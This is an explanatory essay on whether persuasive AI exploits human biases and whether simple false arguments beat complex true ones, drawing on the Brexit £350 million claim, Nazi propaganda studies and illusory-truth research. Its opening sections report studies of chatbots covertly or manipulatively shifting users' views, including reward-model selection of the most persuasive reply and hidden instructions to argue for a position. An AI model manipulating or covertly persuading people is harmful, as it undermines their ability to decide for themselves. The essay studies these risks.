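# How persuasive AI can exploit human biases, and when simple arguments beat correct complex ones

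## Persuasion, manipulation and three kinds of simple argument

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence, usually a chatbot, to change what people believe or do. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write fluent replies, and whoever deploys it can instruct it to argue for a position. In the experiments of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), chatbots shifted attitudes more than laypeople and elite competitive debaters did. The researchers then compared the chatbots with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

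People who worry about persuasive AI usually have one of two concerns. Chatbots might persuade people by exploiting predictable weaknesses in human judgement, where a fair argument would have failed. Or they might benefit from a general human preference for whatever is easy to take in, so that a simple wrong argument beats a correct complicated one. Both ideas are hard to test as stated, because "exploit", "simple" and "beat" each have several meanings, and a finding about one meaning is often no evidence about another.

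### Persuasion and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) defines persuasion as influence on a belief or action that a person can, at least in theory, resist. This excludes coercion, such as a mugger forcing someone to hand over a wallet. A car mechanic who talks a customer into new brakes is using persuasion, and she can do this in several ways.

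Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence. For example, a mechanic shows a customer his worn brake pad and explains how it affects his stopping distance. He can look at the pad, ask another garage, and say no. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents the facts, in a way likely to damage the person's ability to decide well. Suppose the brakes will last another year, but the mechanic asks the customer to picture his children in hospital. She has said nothing false, but she has raised a fear out of proportion to the risk. Deception is manipulation that deliberately creates a false belief, for example by passing off a worn pad from another car as his. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) used these definitions in Google DeepMind's experiments.

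Writers define "persuasion" differently. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves the word for offering reasons that people can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as separate. The wider sense, which includes manipulation, is more practical for reading experiments, because most of them record that people changed their minds but provide much less evidence of how.

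Persuasion and manipulation are also hard to separate in real conversations, as El-Sayed and colleagues admit. In their example, a fitness coach cites the proven health benefits of exercise and, in the same session, shames the client about their body. Philosophers have not agreed on where the line is either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main theories into three families, and each one misses obvious cases. The first defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason altogether. That covers subliminal advertising as people imagine it, but not a guilt trip, which the victim notices and thinks about. If the definition is broadened to any non-rational influence, even dressing up for a job interview counts as manipulation. The second family defines manipulation as trickery, which covers Iago feeding Othello false suspicions but not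 a teenager openly nagging for a new phone. The third defines it as pressure, which covers the nagging but not Iago.

A further difficulty for AI is that many philosophical definitions require the manipulator to intend the effect. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this by asking whether an output is likely to convince people by such means, regardless of what happens inside the system. That seems the right choice for a chatbot, though it leaves many borderline cases. In those cases, naming the feature that someone objects to, such as a false figure or an invented deadline, helps more than arguing over whether to call it manipulation.

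### Shortcuts, biases and the feeling of ease

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that usually works, such as a tourist picking a busy restaurant over an empty one. Another is treating a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which it often is.

A cognitive bias is a predictable way in which people's judgement departs from what the evidence or their own goals support. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% of patients survive it than when told that 10% die, although the two statements report the same fact. Biases are useful to persuaders because they are predictable. A surgeon who knows how each wording affects patients' decisions can choose the one that favours the decision the surgeon wants.

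Processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes something in, matters most for simple arguments because people tend to read ease as a sign of truth. *Processing of veracity cues* describes a well-known test by the psychologists Reber and Schwarz, who showed people true and false statements on a white background, some in black ink and some in hard-to-read yellow. Readers judged the yellow statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the black ones more often than that, whether or not they were true. In an everyday example, *Make It Short and Easy* found that the complexity of a seller's username affects how much people trust the seller, beyond the effect of the seller's actual reputation.

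*The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* sets out the usual explanation, which is that people learn over a lifetime that statements that are easy to process are more often true, and so come to use ease as a cue. Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, so people are more likely to judge a statement true if they have encountered it before (the illusory truth effect). Ink colour is a clean test of ease because the reader has little else to go on. But none of this shows how much ease matters in an argument about immigration or tax, where people already have opinions.

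A persuader can find what works by trial and selection, without a theory of why it works, using a reward model, which is a second model trained to score replies. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained one on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This kind of selection will favour replies that exploit a bias if those replies raise the score, even if nobody designed the system to exploit it.

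### Judging the process and judging the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish between the process harm and the outcome harm of manipulation. Process harm occurs when the influence bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. Outcome harm occurs when the influence changes their beliefs or behaviour in a way that leaves them worse off.

A good process of persuasion can still lead to a bad outcome, and the reverse is also possible. Someone may hear excellent reasons to give a child a nutritious meal, and do so without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. The outcome is bad even though the process was faultless. A friend might also use a guilt trip to stop a woman from going back to an abusive partner. She is better off, but most people would still prefer that the friend had found an honest way to do it, so harm alone cannot explain what is wrong with manipulation.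 When an attempt at manipulation fails, the persuader has tried to subvert somebody's judgement but has changed nothing.

Outcomes are easier to measure than process. Researchers can ask people what they believe, or watch what they sign and buy. To study process, they mostly have the text, in which they can count appeals to fear or false promises but cannot see how a reader reached a conclusion. Suppose two people read the same reply containing twenty accurate facts. One weighs each fact and changes her mind for good reasons, while the other gives in only because there are so many. A survey would record the same shift for both.

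A correct but complicated argument can also be manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues say in a note that technical language the listener cannot follow does not count as rational persuasion, even if every step is valid, because it gives the listener nothing to reason with. By that standard, an expert who wins an argument because her audience can't follow it has manipulated them.

### Three senses of "simple"

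An argument can be simple because it uses easy words, gives few causes, or makes few claims. Here are four invented explanations of why a town's shops are closing.

| Answer | Easy words? | Few causes? | Few claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Parking charges killed the high street." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Retail attrition is attributable to elevated kerbside tariffs." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Rents went up, people shop online, and the bus stopped running." | Yes | No | Fairly |
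| A chatbot's five plain paragraphs on parking charges, with twenty figures | Yes | Yes | No |

The chatbot's answer is easy enough for a child to read and has a single villain, but it is by far the longest of the four answers and has the highest claim density. Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation.

Of the mechanisms described on the previous pages, fluency should favour easy words, while the shortcut of treating many arguments as a strong case should favour many claims, which is the opposite of simplicity in the third column. Using simpler words could therefore make a case more persuasive while shortening it makes it less persuasive, even in the same conversation.

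An argument of any of the three kinds can be true or false. The parking slogan, for example, might be right. To find out whether simplicity helps a false argument beat a true one, an experimenter has to change one feature and hold the others constant, and real campaigns don't do that. If the false argument is also shorter, angrier and better known, nobody can tell which of those features made it more persuasive.

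### Attention, belief and choice

"Winning" has the same trouble. An argument can get noticed, it can get believed, and it can change what somebody does.

Political scientists have long split persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) applied that split to campaign budgets in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They estimated that a chatbot campaign would spend $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. They still judged the present threat small, because it is hard to get large numbers of voters into such conversations. Simon agrees that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them.

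Changing people's opinions more also does not reliably make them more likely to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots urge British adults to sign real petitions, and measured both their opinion of the petition and whether they signed. Across fifteen combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the effect on opinion and the effect on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In a second study, which compared eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18. With only fifteen and eight data points, the studies could have missed a moderate correlation. But the pattern makes sense, because opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had.

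An argument can win attention, belief or choices, but hardly any evidence covers all three. Clicks on a headline measure only attention. An experiment with paid participants measures belief and sometimes choice, but it doesn't test whether the argument could win attention, because the participants are paid to listen. An election result records choices, but so many influences act on voters at once that it is nearly impossible to determine how much any one slogan contributed.

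### How researchers measure an effect

In the standard experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, a chatbot argues with them, and they rate their agreement again. Opinions also change for other reasons, so a randomly assigned control group goes through the same steps without the persuasion. The effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings.

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers study a town that is about to vote on a tram line. They give 1,000 residents a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue for the tram whenever transport comes up, and another 1,000 the same chatbot without the instruction. Both groups initially rate the tram 50 on average. A month later, the first group's average is 54. The second group's is 52, perhaps because the local paper ran a favorable story about the tram. The first group would have risen by 2 points anyway,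 so the effect of the instruction is 54 − 52 = 2 percentage points.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation of the tram ratings is 25, the effect is 2 ÷ 25 = 0.08 standard deviations.

Now suppose that only 500 of the first 1,000 had a conversation in which the tram came up. The 2 points are then the average effect of being assigned to the persuasive chatbot, including on the half who never received the argument. EGAP's *10 Types of Treatment Effect You Should Know About*, a guide from a network of social scientists, gives the example of a health agency that can mail people cards urging them to take aspirin for a headache but can't make them take it. To estimate the effect of receiving the argument, researchers divide the effect of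 assignment by the extra share of people who received the argument because of the assignment. Here that is 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 points, or 0.16 standard deviations. The division is valid only if the assignment had no effect on the people it failed to reach and didn't stop anyone from having a conversation about the tram that they would otherwise have had.

Skipping this and comparing the 500 directly with the control group could overstate the chatbot's effect, because people who bring up transport may have liked trams to begin with. Suppose the 500 end on 60, which is 8 points above the control group's 52. If they started on 54, and the other half of their group on 46, then half of that 8-point gap existed before the chatbot wrote anything.

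How large a result sounds depends partly on what the control group did and what "percentage points" means. In the petition experiments, the control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs information cards that already leaned one way, so their figures measure what a chatbot adds to slanted information. "Percentage points" can mean an average shift on a 0–100 scale or a change in the share of people who do something. If 31% of the first tram group sign a petition and 30% of the second do, that is also an effect of 1 percentage point, but it is not comparable with the 2 above.

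*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports one result in several of these units. A single openly persuasive conversation about a universal basic income moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale, which is equivalent to about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The same conversation moved the share of people on the chatbot's side in a hypothetical ballot on $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. When a chatbot instead slipped its arguments into ordinary use, the effect of being assigned to that chatbot was 0.034 standard deviations, and the estimated effect of receiving at least one such argument was 0.068. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a company that wants to know how instructing its chatbot to do this would affect all its users, because the larger one applies only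 to people the arguments reached.

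## The £350 million claim in the Brexit referendum

On 23 June 2016 the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union. Vote Leave, the official Leave campaign, had toured the country in a bus with a slogan on its side. *Letter to Keir Starmer* (Norgrove, 2018) quotes the slogan as "We send the EU £350 million a week; let's fund our NHS instead." The NHS is Britain's tax-funded health service. The £350 million figure was wrong, and many people on the losing side concluded that a simple lie had beaten a complicated truth. The case is a fairly good test of that idea because official statisticians published the correct figures during the campaign, pollsters asked people whether they believed the claim, and the man who ran Vote Leave later wrote at length about why he used it.

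### The arithmetic

The number came from a real table, which the Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes every year, of official payments between Britain and the EU's institutions. Andrew Dilnot, chair of the UK Statistics Authority, the official watchdog, sent the table to a member of parliament three months before the vote (Dilnot, 2016, *Letter from Sir Andrew Dilnot to Bernard Jenkin MP*). Here are the figures for 2014, the latest year then available, each divided by 52 and rounded.

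| 2014 | £ million a year | £ million a week |
|---|---|---|
| Gross contribution | 19,107 | 367 |
| Rebate | 4,416 | 85 |
| Contribution after the rebate | 14,691 | 283 |
| Other money returned to Britain | 4,819 | 93 |
| Net contribution | 9,872 | 190 |

The rebate was a discount of £85 million a week on Britain's contribution. Britain subtracted it before transferring any money, so about a quarter of the amount in the claim "We send the EU £350 million" was never sent.

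The second half of the slogan had a larger error, because it implied that the whole £350 million could be spent on hospitals. Another £93 million a week came back from the EU, more than half of it for farming and rural development. After leaving, the government would have had to pay for those things itself or cut them. Subtracting this money as well leaves £190 million, a little over half the figure on the bus.

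Even the £190 million is open to argument. It does not subtract about £1.4 billion a year in EU grants paid directly to private bodies, such as research funding, or about £0.8 billion that counted towards Britain's overseas aid target, which Britain might have kept spending anyway. The website InFacts subtracted both from a forecast net contribution of £8.5 billion for 2015 and got £6.3 billion, or about £121 million a week. In a note attached to Dilnot's letter, the deputy national statistician Jonathan Athow said that whether to subtract them depends on the question being asked and on assumptions about what a government would do after leaving. The European Commission counts the private grants and times some payments differently, and its figures gave a net £5.7 billion for 2014, or £110 million a week.

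All these sums are small compared with total public spending, which the ONS (2016) put at £798 billion for 2014. The net contribution was about 1.2% of that.

### The official correction and what people believed

On 15 April 2016 the MP Norman Lamb complained to the Authority that Vote Leave had repeatedly used the figure. Six days later, about two months before the referendum, Dilnot replied that it was "potentially misleading" to use the figure alongside the suggestion that Britain could spend the money elsewhere. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, reported his reply that day. Vote Leave kept using the figure. One of its posters, which the ONS later quoted, read "Let's give our NHS the £350 million the EU takes every week".

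On 27 May, four weeks before the vote, the UK Statistics Authority (2016) called the continued use of a gross figure as if it were a net one "misleading", where it had earlier said "potentially misleading". It said that this use undermined trust in official statistics. The same day, Dilnot told Dominic Cummings, Vote Leave's campaign director, that the £19.1 billion behind the claim was not an amount Britain paid each year.

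Boris Johnson, who had helped lead the Leave campaign, used the figure again after the referendum, in September 2017, when he was foreign secretary. David Norgrove, Dilnot's successor, wrote to him that this was "a clear misuse of official statistics". Four months later Johnson said the figure on the bus had been too low, though in the same interview he accepted that only "about half" of the gross contribution might be available for public services.

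By mid-June 2016, 78% of people had heard the claim, according to an Ipsos poll recorded in What UK Thinks' *Have you heard of the claim that Britain sends £350 million* (2016). In the same poll, 47% thought it was true, 39% thought it was false and 14% didn't know. More than two years later, the Policy Institute at King's surveyed 2,206 adults with Ipsos for *Brexit misperceptions* (2018). Two-thirds had heard the claim, and of those, 42% thought it was true and 36% thought it was false. The results may not be directly comparable, because the later percentages cover only people who had heard the claim. But they give little sign that the corrections persuaded many believers.

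Belief in the claim was closely tied to which side people backed in the referendum. In 2018, 65% of Labour supporters and 64% of Conservative supporters who had backed Leave thought it was true, compared with 20% of Labour supporters who had backed Remain. This makes it hard to infer that the claim caused people to vote Leave, since some may have believed it because they already supported Leave.

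### Why the correction was harder to state

Anyone correcting the slogan first had to choose a number. Britain sent £283 million a week, but pointing this out sounded like a quibble and still left the listener with an enormous sum. Giving the true cost of £190 million corrected the implication about how much money was available for the NHS, but that wasn't the amount Britain sent.

Five days before the vote, an editorial in *The Times* attacking the claim wrongly told readers that, according to the Authority, Britain sent £136 million a week. Full Fact's *£136 million a week is not what the UK sends* (2016) explained that this figure was a five-year average of what remained after subtracting all the EU money that came back to Britain, including private grants. On 2015 figures, Britain sent about £250 million a week. Full Fact added that the choice of figure was a matter of judgement, since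 some people cared about the net cost and others objected that Britain didn't control how the EU spent the returned money.

A reader who finished the ONS's explainer of 25 May would know much more about the subject, but its accuracy left no simple sentence to repeat to a neighbour. Near the top, the ONS warns that none of the figures fully reflects the costs and benefits of membership. It gives two estimates of the 2015 net contribution, £8.5 billion and £10.6 billion, both subject to revision.

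The Leave side could also switch to safer wording when challenged. Full Fact's *Vote Leave "facts" leaflet* records that the campaign's leaflet gave £350 million as what the EU "costs", then added that Britain got less than half of it back. This gave the campaign an answer to anyone who accused it of hiding the returned money. Johnson at different times described the sum as money that Britain "contributes" and as money it did "not control". Even the watchdog struggled to describe the problem clearly. When Norgrove wrote that Johnson had confused gross and net contributions, Full Fact judged Norgrove's wording unclear.

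Opponents could hardly deny the figure without repeating it. David Cameron, the prime minister and leading Remain campaigner, said on television that "the 350 million isn't true", and Full Fact then quoted him in a fact-check. Campaigners had met the same problem in 2011, when Britain held a referendum on changing its voting system and the side opposing the change said the new system would cost £250 million. The figure drew scorn, but that side won easily. A member of the losing side asked, in words the New Statesman reported, "how do you repudiate it without repeating it?" The BBC linked this history to the enthusiasm of Vote Leave's chief executive, Matthew Elliott, for the £350 million figure.

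In *Dominic Cummings: how the Brexit referendum was won*, Cummings writes that Vote Leave sometimes used the words "we send the EU £350m" deliberately "to provoke people into argument", and that this worked much better than he had expected. If the illusory truth effect operated here, each rebuttal may have made the claim feel slightly truer, but the polls can't show whether it did. The effect on the agenda is easier to see, because while the two sides argued over whether Britain sent £50 million a day or £26 million, they were discussing the membership fee. Full Fact pointed out that most economists expected leaving to affect the economy by much more than the fee.

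### Did the claim decide the vote?

Cummings thinks Leave would have lost without the £350 million claim. He says Vote Leave's research found it the most effective argument with the undecided fifth of voters and with almost every other group. Even among supporters of UKIP, a party founded to leave the EU, it did as well as immigration. He argues that for millions of people the NHS money was an argument about living standards, which was supposed to be Remain's best subject. Andrew Cooper, Remain's director of strategy, said afterwards that the power of the figure "can't be overstated".

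But Cummings also says that Leave would have lost without the immigration issue. He thinks it would probably have lost, too, if Cameron had made any one of several decisions differently, or if Johnson or his colleague Michael Gove had stayed out of the campaign. These claims can all be true because the vote was so close that several factors, including some with small effects, could each have decided it. By his count, the result would have been reversed if about 600,000 people, just over 1% of registered voters, had voted the other way. So even if the £350 million claim did decide the vote, it may have changed the minds of only about one registered voter in a hundred.

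He gives reasons to discount his own account too. Winners tend to treat victory as proof of whatever they believed beforehand, and he says that "Maybe Leave won regardless of or even despite my ideas." His evidence comes from the campaign's own polls and focus groups, which can show what arguments people respond to but not how many votes an argument changed. Elliott still seems to trust the method. In 2026 he argued against rejoining the EU with a single figure, £22 billion a year, which he compared to three times the prisons budget, according to GB News' *Rejoining the EU will cost £22billion a year*.

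Cummings rejects the idea that simple lies beat a complex truth. He says that people on the Remain side expected to win partly because defending the status quo is simpler than arguing for change, and that after the vote the same people said the EU was too complicated to explain. In his view, voters chose between two simple stories, and Leave's was more compelling.

The polls give this some support. Remain had its own short claim with one large number, that leaving would cost each household £4,300 a year. Remain's staff thought it "more relatable" than Leave's figure, according to the New Statesman. When Ipsos asked whether households would lose that much and become permanently poorer, 17% said true and 70% said false. People were nearly three times as likely to believe Leave's claim, so being simple was clearly not enough. One difference that may explain the gap is that the £4,300 was a forecast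 from a government many voters distrusted, while the £350 million was about the present and was based on an official table.

Another problem with treating the bus as a win for simplicity is that a truer slogan would have been just as simple. The false part was the number, and Vote Leave could have painted "We send the EU £280 million a week" instead, which is close to the truth. That slogan might not have worked as well if Cummings is right that the row helped, but then the false number's advantage came from provoking opponents and getting attention.

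There is little direct evidence of how the claim affected votes. In the last week of the campaign, Savanta asked people how the claim that Britain could save £350 million a week had affected them. According to What UK Thinks, 37% said it made them more likely to vote Leave, 16% said more likely to vote Remain, and 46% said it made no difference. The large apparent net gain for Leave may not reflect changed votes, because someone who had decided years earlier could still tell a pollster that a favourite argument made them "more likely" to vote Leave, and people are often wrong about what changed their minds.

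*For and Against Brexit* (2018), a survey experiment, is the closest thing to causal evidence. It tested the effect of framing the issue with arguments for or against EU membership. The large potential effects came from the pro-EU arguments. The researchers suggest that voters had already taken the case against the EU into account, while few people had made the case for it. If so, one more anti-EU argument might have persuaded few people. But the experiment tested general frames, so it cannot show what effect the £350 million claim had.

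Even a randomised experiment on the slogan could have missed much of its effect. By June nearly four in five people had heard the claim, so most of any control group would already have known it. An experiment on individuals also cannot recreate weeks of televised argument that the whole country could watch. Nobody can now work out how Britain would have voted if the bus had carried a different number.

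### A model in which simple explanations keep returning

A slogan has to work within one campaign. *Misspecified Politics and the Recurrence of Populism* (Levy, Razin and Young, 2022) describes a slower way for simple explanations to win, without slogans or lies.

They imagine two groups of voters who want the same thing, such as less crime. The complex group thinks that crime depends on policing and also on social policies, such as education and jobs. The simple group thinks that only policing matters. The true relation in their two-policy example is

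y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε

where y is how well things turn out, x₁ is policing, x₂ is social policy, β₁ and β₂ are their true effects, and ε is luck. Both groups watch the same results and estimate the effects by ordinary regression, the standard statistical method for fitting a line to data. The simple group, however, is certain that β₂ is zero and never reconsiders.

Suppose that both true effects are 1 and luck plays no role, so the outcome is x₁ + x₂. A complex government sets both policies to 1 and gets 2. Simple voters see one unit of policing and a result of 2, so after seeing this enough times they conclude that policing has an effect of 2. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. If the simple group then takes over with two units to divide as it likes, it puts both into policing (x₁ = 2, x₂ = 0), expects 4 and gets 2.

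That version makes the mistake look harmless, because the result is no worse than before. The paper uses a stricter budget, in which the sum of the squares of the two policies cannot exceed a fixed amount. If that amount is 2, a government can still set both policies to 1, but a government that spends everything on policing can only reach √2, or about 1.41. With a belief of 2, it expects 2 × 1.41 = 2.83 and gets 1.41, so everyone is worse off than under the complex government, including the people who voted for the change.

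In the model, voting takes effort, so the side that thinks it has more to lose from the other side's policy turns out more voters and wins. Levy and colleagues prove that this is always the side that expects a better result from its own policy than the other side expects from its own. The complex group expects a result of 2, while simple voters who credit policing with an effect b expect 1.41 × b. The simple voters therefore win once b passes 1.41, well before it reaches 2.

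At that point simple voters expect about 2, get 1.41, and lower their estimate of what policing can do. Soon they are less keen than the complex group and lose power. The complex government then sets policing back to 1 and again achieves 2. Simple voters had expected only about 1.41 from so little policing, so they conclude that policing works better than they thought. Their enthusiasm returns, and the cycle starts again. Meanwhile, they see social spending as waste or even corruption, which the paper connects to populist anger at elites.

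Neither group stays in power permanently. In this example, the simple group governs 1 ÷ (1 + √2) of the time, or about 41%, and a simulation of 10 million periods gave almost exactly that share. The more important the neglected policies are, the more extreme the simple group's beliefs become and the less often it governs. If social policy had an effect of 3 instead of 1, the simple group's share under the formula would be about 24%. Luck also matters, because when random shocks were large, almost every change of power came with a bad shock. Under those conditions, simple governments lasted 25.5 periods on average and complex ones lasted 37.

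In this simplified model, the two groups are the same size, politicians carry out their supporters' ideal policy without considering what voters will learn from it, and nobody tries to persuade anybody. Some assumptions can change without affecting the result. For example, the complex group can also be wrong, provided that the simple group considers only some of the causes that the complex group does. But if the groups have no causes in common, one of them may govern forever. If voters allow for an unknown baseline level of crime, the cycles disappear unless the budget varies over time.

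Most of the argument depends on the assumption that simple voters never change their list of causes. These voters are too optimistic every time their own side governs and too pessimistic every time the other side does, so a curious person would eventually suspect that the list was missing something. Levy and colleagues reply that people may struggle to discover their mistake if they have no data on policies they consider irrelevant, but admit that how people change their models is an open question.

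The 2016 referendum fits the model only loosely, because it was a single vote on a question that governments hadn't repeatedly tested in both directions. The model is more useful as a warning about what election results can show. Its simple voters aren't swayed by simple wording, and they draw the right conclusions from their data, given what they think matters. So a simple explanation's victory in an election doesn't by itself show that simplicity made it more persuasive.

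### When the wrong story is the more complicated one

Wrong explanations can also persuade people without being simple. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) describes a framework in which a persuader offers a way of interpreting facts that everyone already has. In this framework, people find an interpretation more convincing when it makes those facts look less surprising. An earlier version of the paper (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) states that a wrong model is often more persuasive because it fits better.

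In an invented example, an investment fund loses to the market in years one, three and five of an eight-year record and beats it in the other years. Its true chance of beating the market is the same every year. For someone who starts with no idea what that chance is, the probability of this exact record is 1 in 504. A salesman says that a new strategy changed everything after year five, so the early years no longer count. If each period has its own unknown chance, as he claims, the probability is 1 in 240. His explanation is false and more complicated, but it fits the record about twice as well. It also raises the estimated chance of success next year from 60% to 80%.

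But if he invented a special reason for each of the eight results, his explanation would fit the record perfectly, the record would no longer be evidence of how good the fund was, and his customer would have no reason to buy. Schwartzstein and Sunderam call this a trade-off between fit and movement, since stories that fit better tend to change people's beliefs less. The right balance depends on the listener, so a persuader with a large audience does better if he can tell people different stories in private. Everyone who saw the bus saw the same slogan, but Vote Leave also sent out nearly a billion targeted digital adverts.

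## Nazi speeches and radio, and the effect of repetition

In *Mein Kampf*, Adolf Hitler wrote that propaganda should keep to a very few points and repeat them as slogans until everybody understood. The Nazi party's vote then rose from under 3% in 1928 to more than 37% in July 1932, and many people have taken this as proof that the method works. The £350 million claim also looked decisive because a campaign repeated something simple and won. But Nazi Germany allows a better test than the Brexit referendum, because Hitler spoke only in some places and radio reception varied by area.

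### Hitler's speeches

Bavaria banned Hitler from speaking in public in March 1925, and many other German states followed. Attendance at Nazi party meetings fell, and the party did badly in several state elections. After Bavaria lifted its ban in March 1927, Hitler made 455 public appearances in six years, to crowds totalling at least 4.5 million, and the party's vote rose sharply. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, tested whether the places he visited moved towards the Nazis more than similar places he didn't visit.

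Hitler's campaign chose where he spoke, so a simple comparison of visited and unvisited places would mislead. The campaign favoured counties with many voters and, once he began to travel by plane in 1932, counties near an airfield. The Nazis were generally less popular in cities than in the countryside. Selb and Munzert therefore estimated each county's chance of a visit from its size, its earlier Nazi vote, its distance from an airfield, speeches there by Joseph Goebbels and several other factors. They then paired each visited county with an unvisited one that had almost the same estimated chance. They counted a county as visited if its main town was within 10 kilometres of a speech. They left the near neighbours of visited counties out of the comparison, since people there might have travelled to hear him.

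They then compared how much the vote changed in each pair. Suppose the Nazi vote rose from 15% to 32% of eligible voters in a visited county, and from 14% to 31% in its paired county. Both rose by 17 points, so the estimated effect of the speech is zero, even though people who attended it would have seen the Nazi vote more than double. This difference-in-differences method assumes that the two counties would have changed by the same amount without the speech. The visited and unvisited counties had followed similar trends before the parliamentary elections of 1932 and 1933, but for 1930 there was no earlier result to check.

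Most of the estimated effects were within one percentage point of zero, and hardly any were statistically significant. Between 1930 and July 1932, when the party made its greatest gains, the estimated effect of a visit on its vote was negative. The largest estimated effect in any election was a 2.4-point drop in turnout in 1930. The drop seems to have hurt the Communists and left the Nazi share unchanged. Selb and Munzert connect it to the violence that accompanied Nazi events, which may have frightened opponents into staying home.

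The exception was the second round of the presidential election in April 1932. President Hindenburg, who had won 49.5% in the first round to Hitler's 30.1%, limited the campaign to six days and didn't campaign himself. Hitler flew around the country and made 21 appearances, up to five in a day. According to IFLScience, this gained him one to two percentage points in the areas where he held rallies, far too little to change the outcome. A persuader should do best in a short, one-sided campaign, because opponents have little time to reply and voters are less likely to forget the message before they vote.

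Selb and Munzert checked whether they had missed a larger effect. The effect was no different in counties that Hitler visited three or more times than in counties he visited once, and large crowds made no clear difference either. His message may also have reached unvisited counties through newspapers or word of mouth, which would shrink the measured effect. They think this spread was limited because the public media were mostly hostile to him and the party's own national paper had few readers.

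Selb and Munzert's study measures only what Hitler's presence added to everything else the party did. Local Nazi speakers and posters carried similar slogans in places he never visited. Two earlier studies found that the Nazi vote grew more where the party held more local events, but they did less to rule out that the party held events where it was already gaining. Selb and Munzert didn't compare simple speeches with complicated ones, so their results can't show whether simplicity helped. The results do show that the party's rise is poor evidence for the power of Hitler's speeches. Selb and Munzert point instead to mass unemployment, weak institutions and voters' detachment from the established parties.

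### Radio before and after the Nazis controlled it

Before 1933 the Nazis had almost no access to radio, and its political broadcasts mostly favoured the government. In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) used this to study what happened when control of radio changed hands. They compared voting in places with better and worse reception, rather than comparing listeners with non-listeners, because people who buy a radio differ from people who don't. They predicted the signal strength in each place from how radio waves weaken as they travel from the transmitter.

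Before the Nazis took power, places with more exposure to radio supported them less. Soon afterwards, as the party took over the mass media, this relationship reversed. Radio propaganda helped the party enrol new members while it consolidated the dictatorship, and later incited anti-Semitic acts and led ordinary citizens to denounce Jews to the authorities.

Before the Nazis controlled radio, they had spent years repeating their message at rallies that people mostly had to choose to attend. Control of radio brought the message into the homes of people who would never have gone to a rally. It also let the Nazis remove broadcasts that argued for the other side. This may have mattered as much, because those broadcasts seem to have reduced the Nazi vote.

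The later effects are harder to interpret as persuasion. By then the party controlled the state and its police, and joining could protect someone's career. Fear and ambition also existed where radio reception was poor, so they can't fully explain the difference between places with good and poor reception. But broadcasts may have worked partly by showing listeners what the new rulers would reward, without changing their views of Jews or the party.

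The effect of the propaganda also depended on what listeners already believed. Adena and colleagues found that anti-Semitic broadcasts were most effective in places where anti-Semitism had historically been high, and had a negative effect where it had historically been low. If repetition alone created belief, the same broadcasts should have pushed both kinds of place in the same direction. A national average would have hidden much of this difference. If acts of persecution rose by 4 per town in half the towns and fell by 4 in the others, the average change would be zero despite the harm done where persecution rose.

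### How repetition makes a statement seem true

Psychologists have studied repetition under much calmer conditions. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino reported the original experiment in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (1977). In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, students rated how sure they were that each of 60 plausible claims was true. Few students would have known the answers. Some claims appeared in all three sessions and others only once. Ratings of the repeated claims rose, whether or not the claims were true, while ratings of the others did not change.

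This is the illusory truth effect, in which people take the ease of reading a familiar statement as a sign that it is true. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber) cites a meta-analysis that put the average effect of word-for-word repetition at 0.53 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation about a basic income had a smaller effect, 0.36, but the two shouldn't be ranked, because people have far less reason to resist trivia about giraffes than a claim about their taxes.

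Most experiments used three repetitions or fewer, far fewer than a propaganda campaign uses. Hassan and Barber showed people obscure trivia statements up to 27 times in a session of about an hour. A week later, the participants rated the same statements, mixed with new ones, from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful). The first experiment had 51 participants and the second had 57.

| Times seen the week before | Average rating, first experiment | Average rating, second experiment |
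|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, having seen a statement once before raised its rating by 0.62 points. The next 26 viewings together added 0.61. Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic, so each doubling of viewings adds about the same amount. Judging by the averages, the curve appears to flatten even faster, and the differences beyond nine viewings were not statistically significant.

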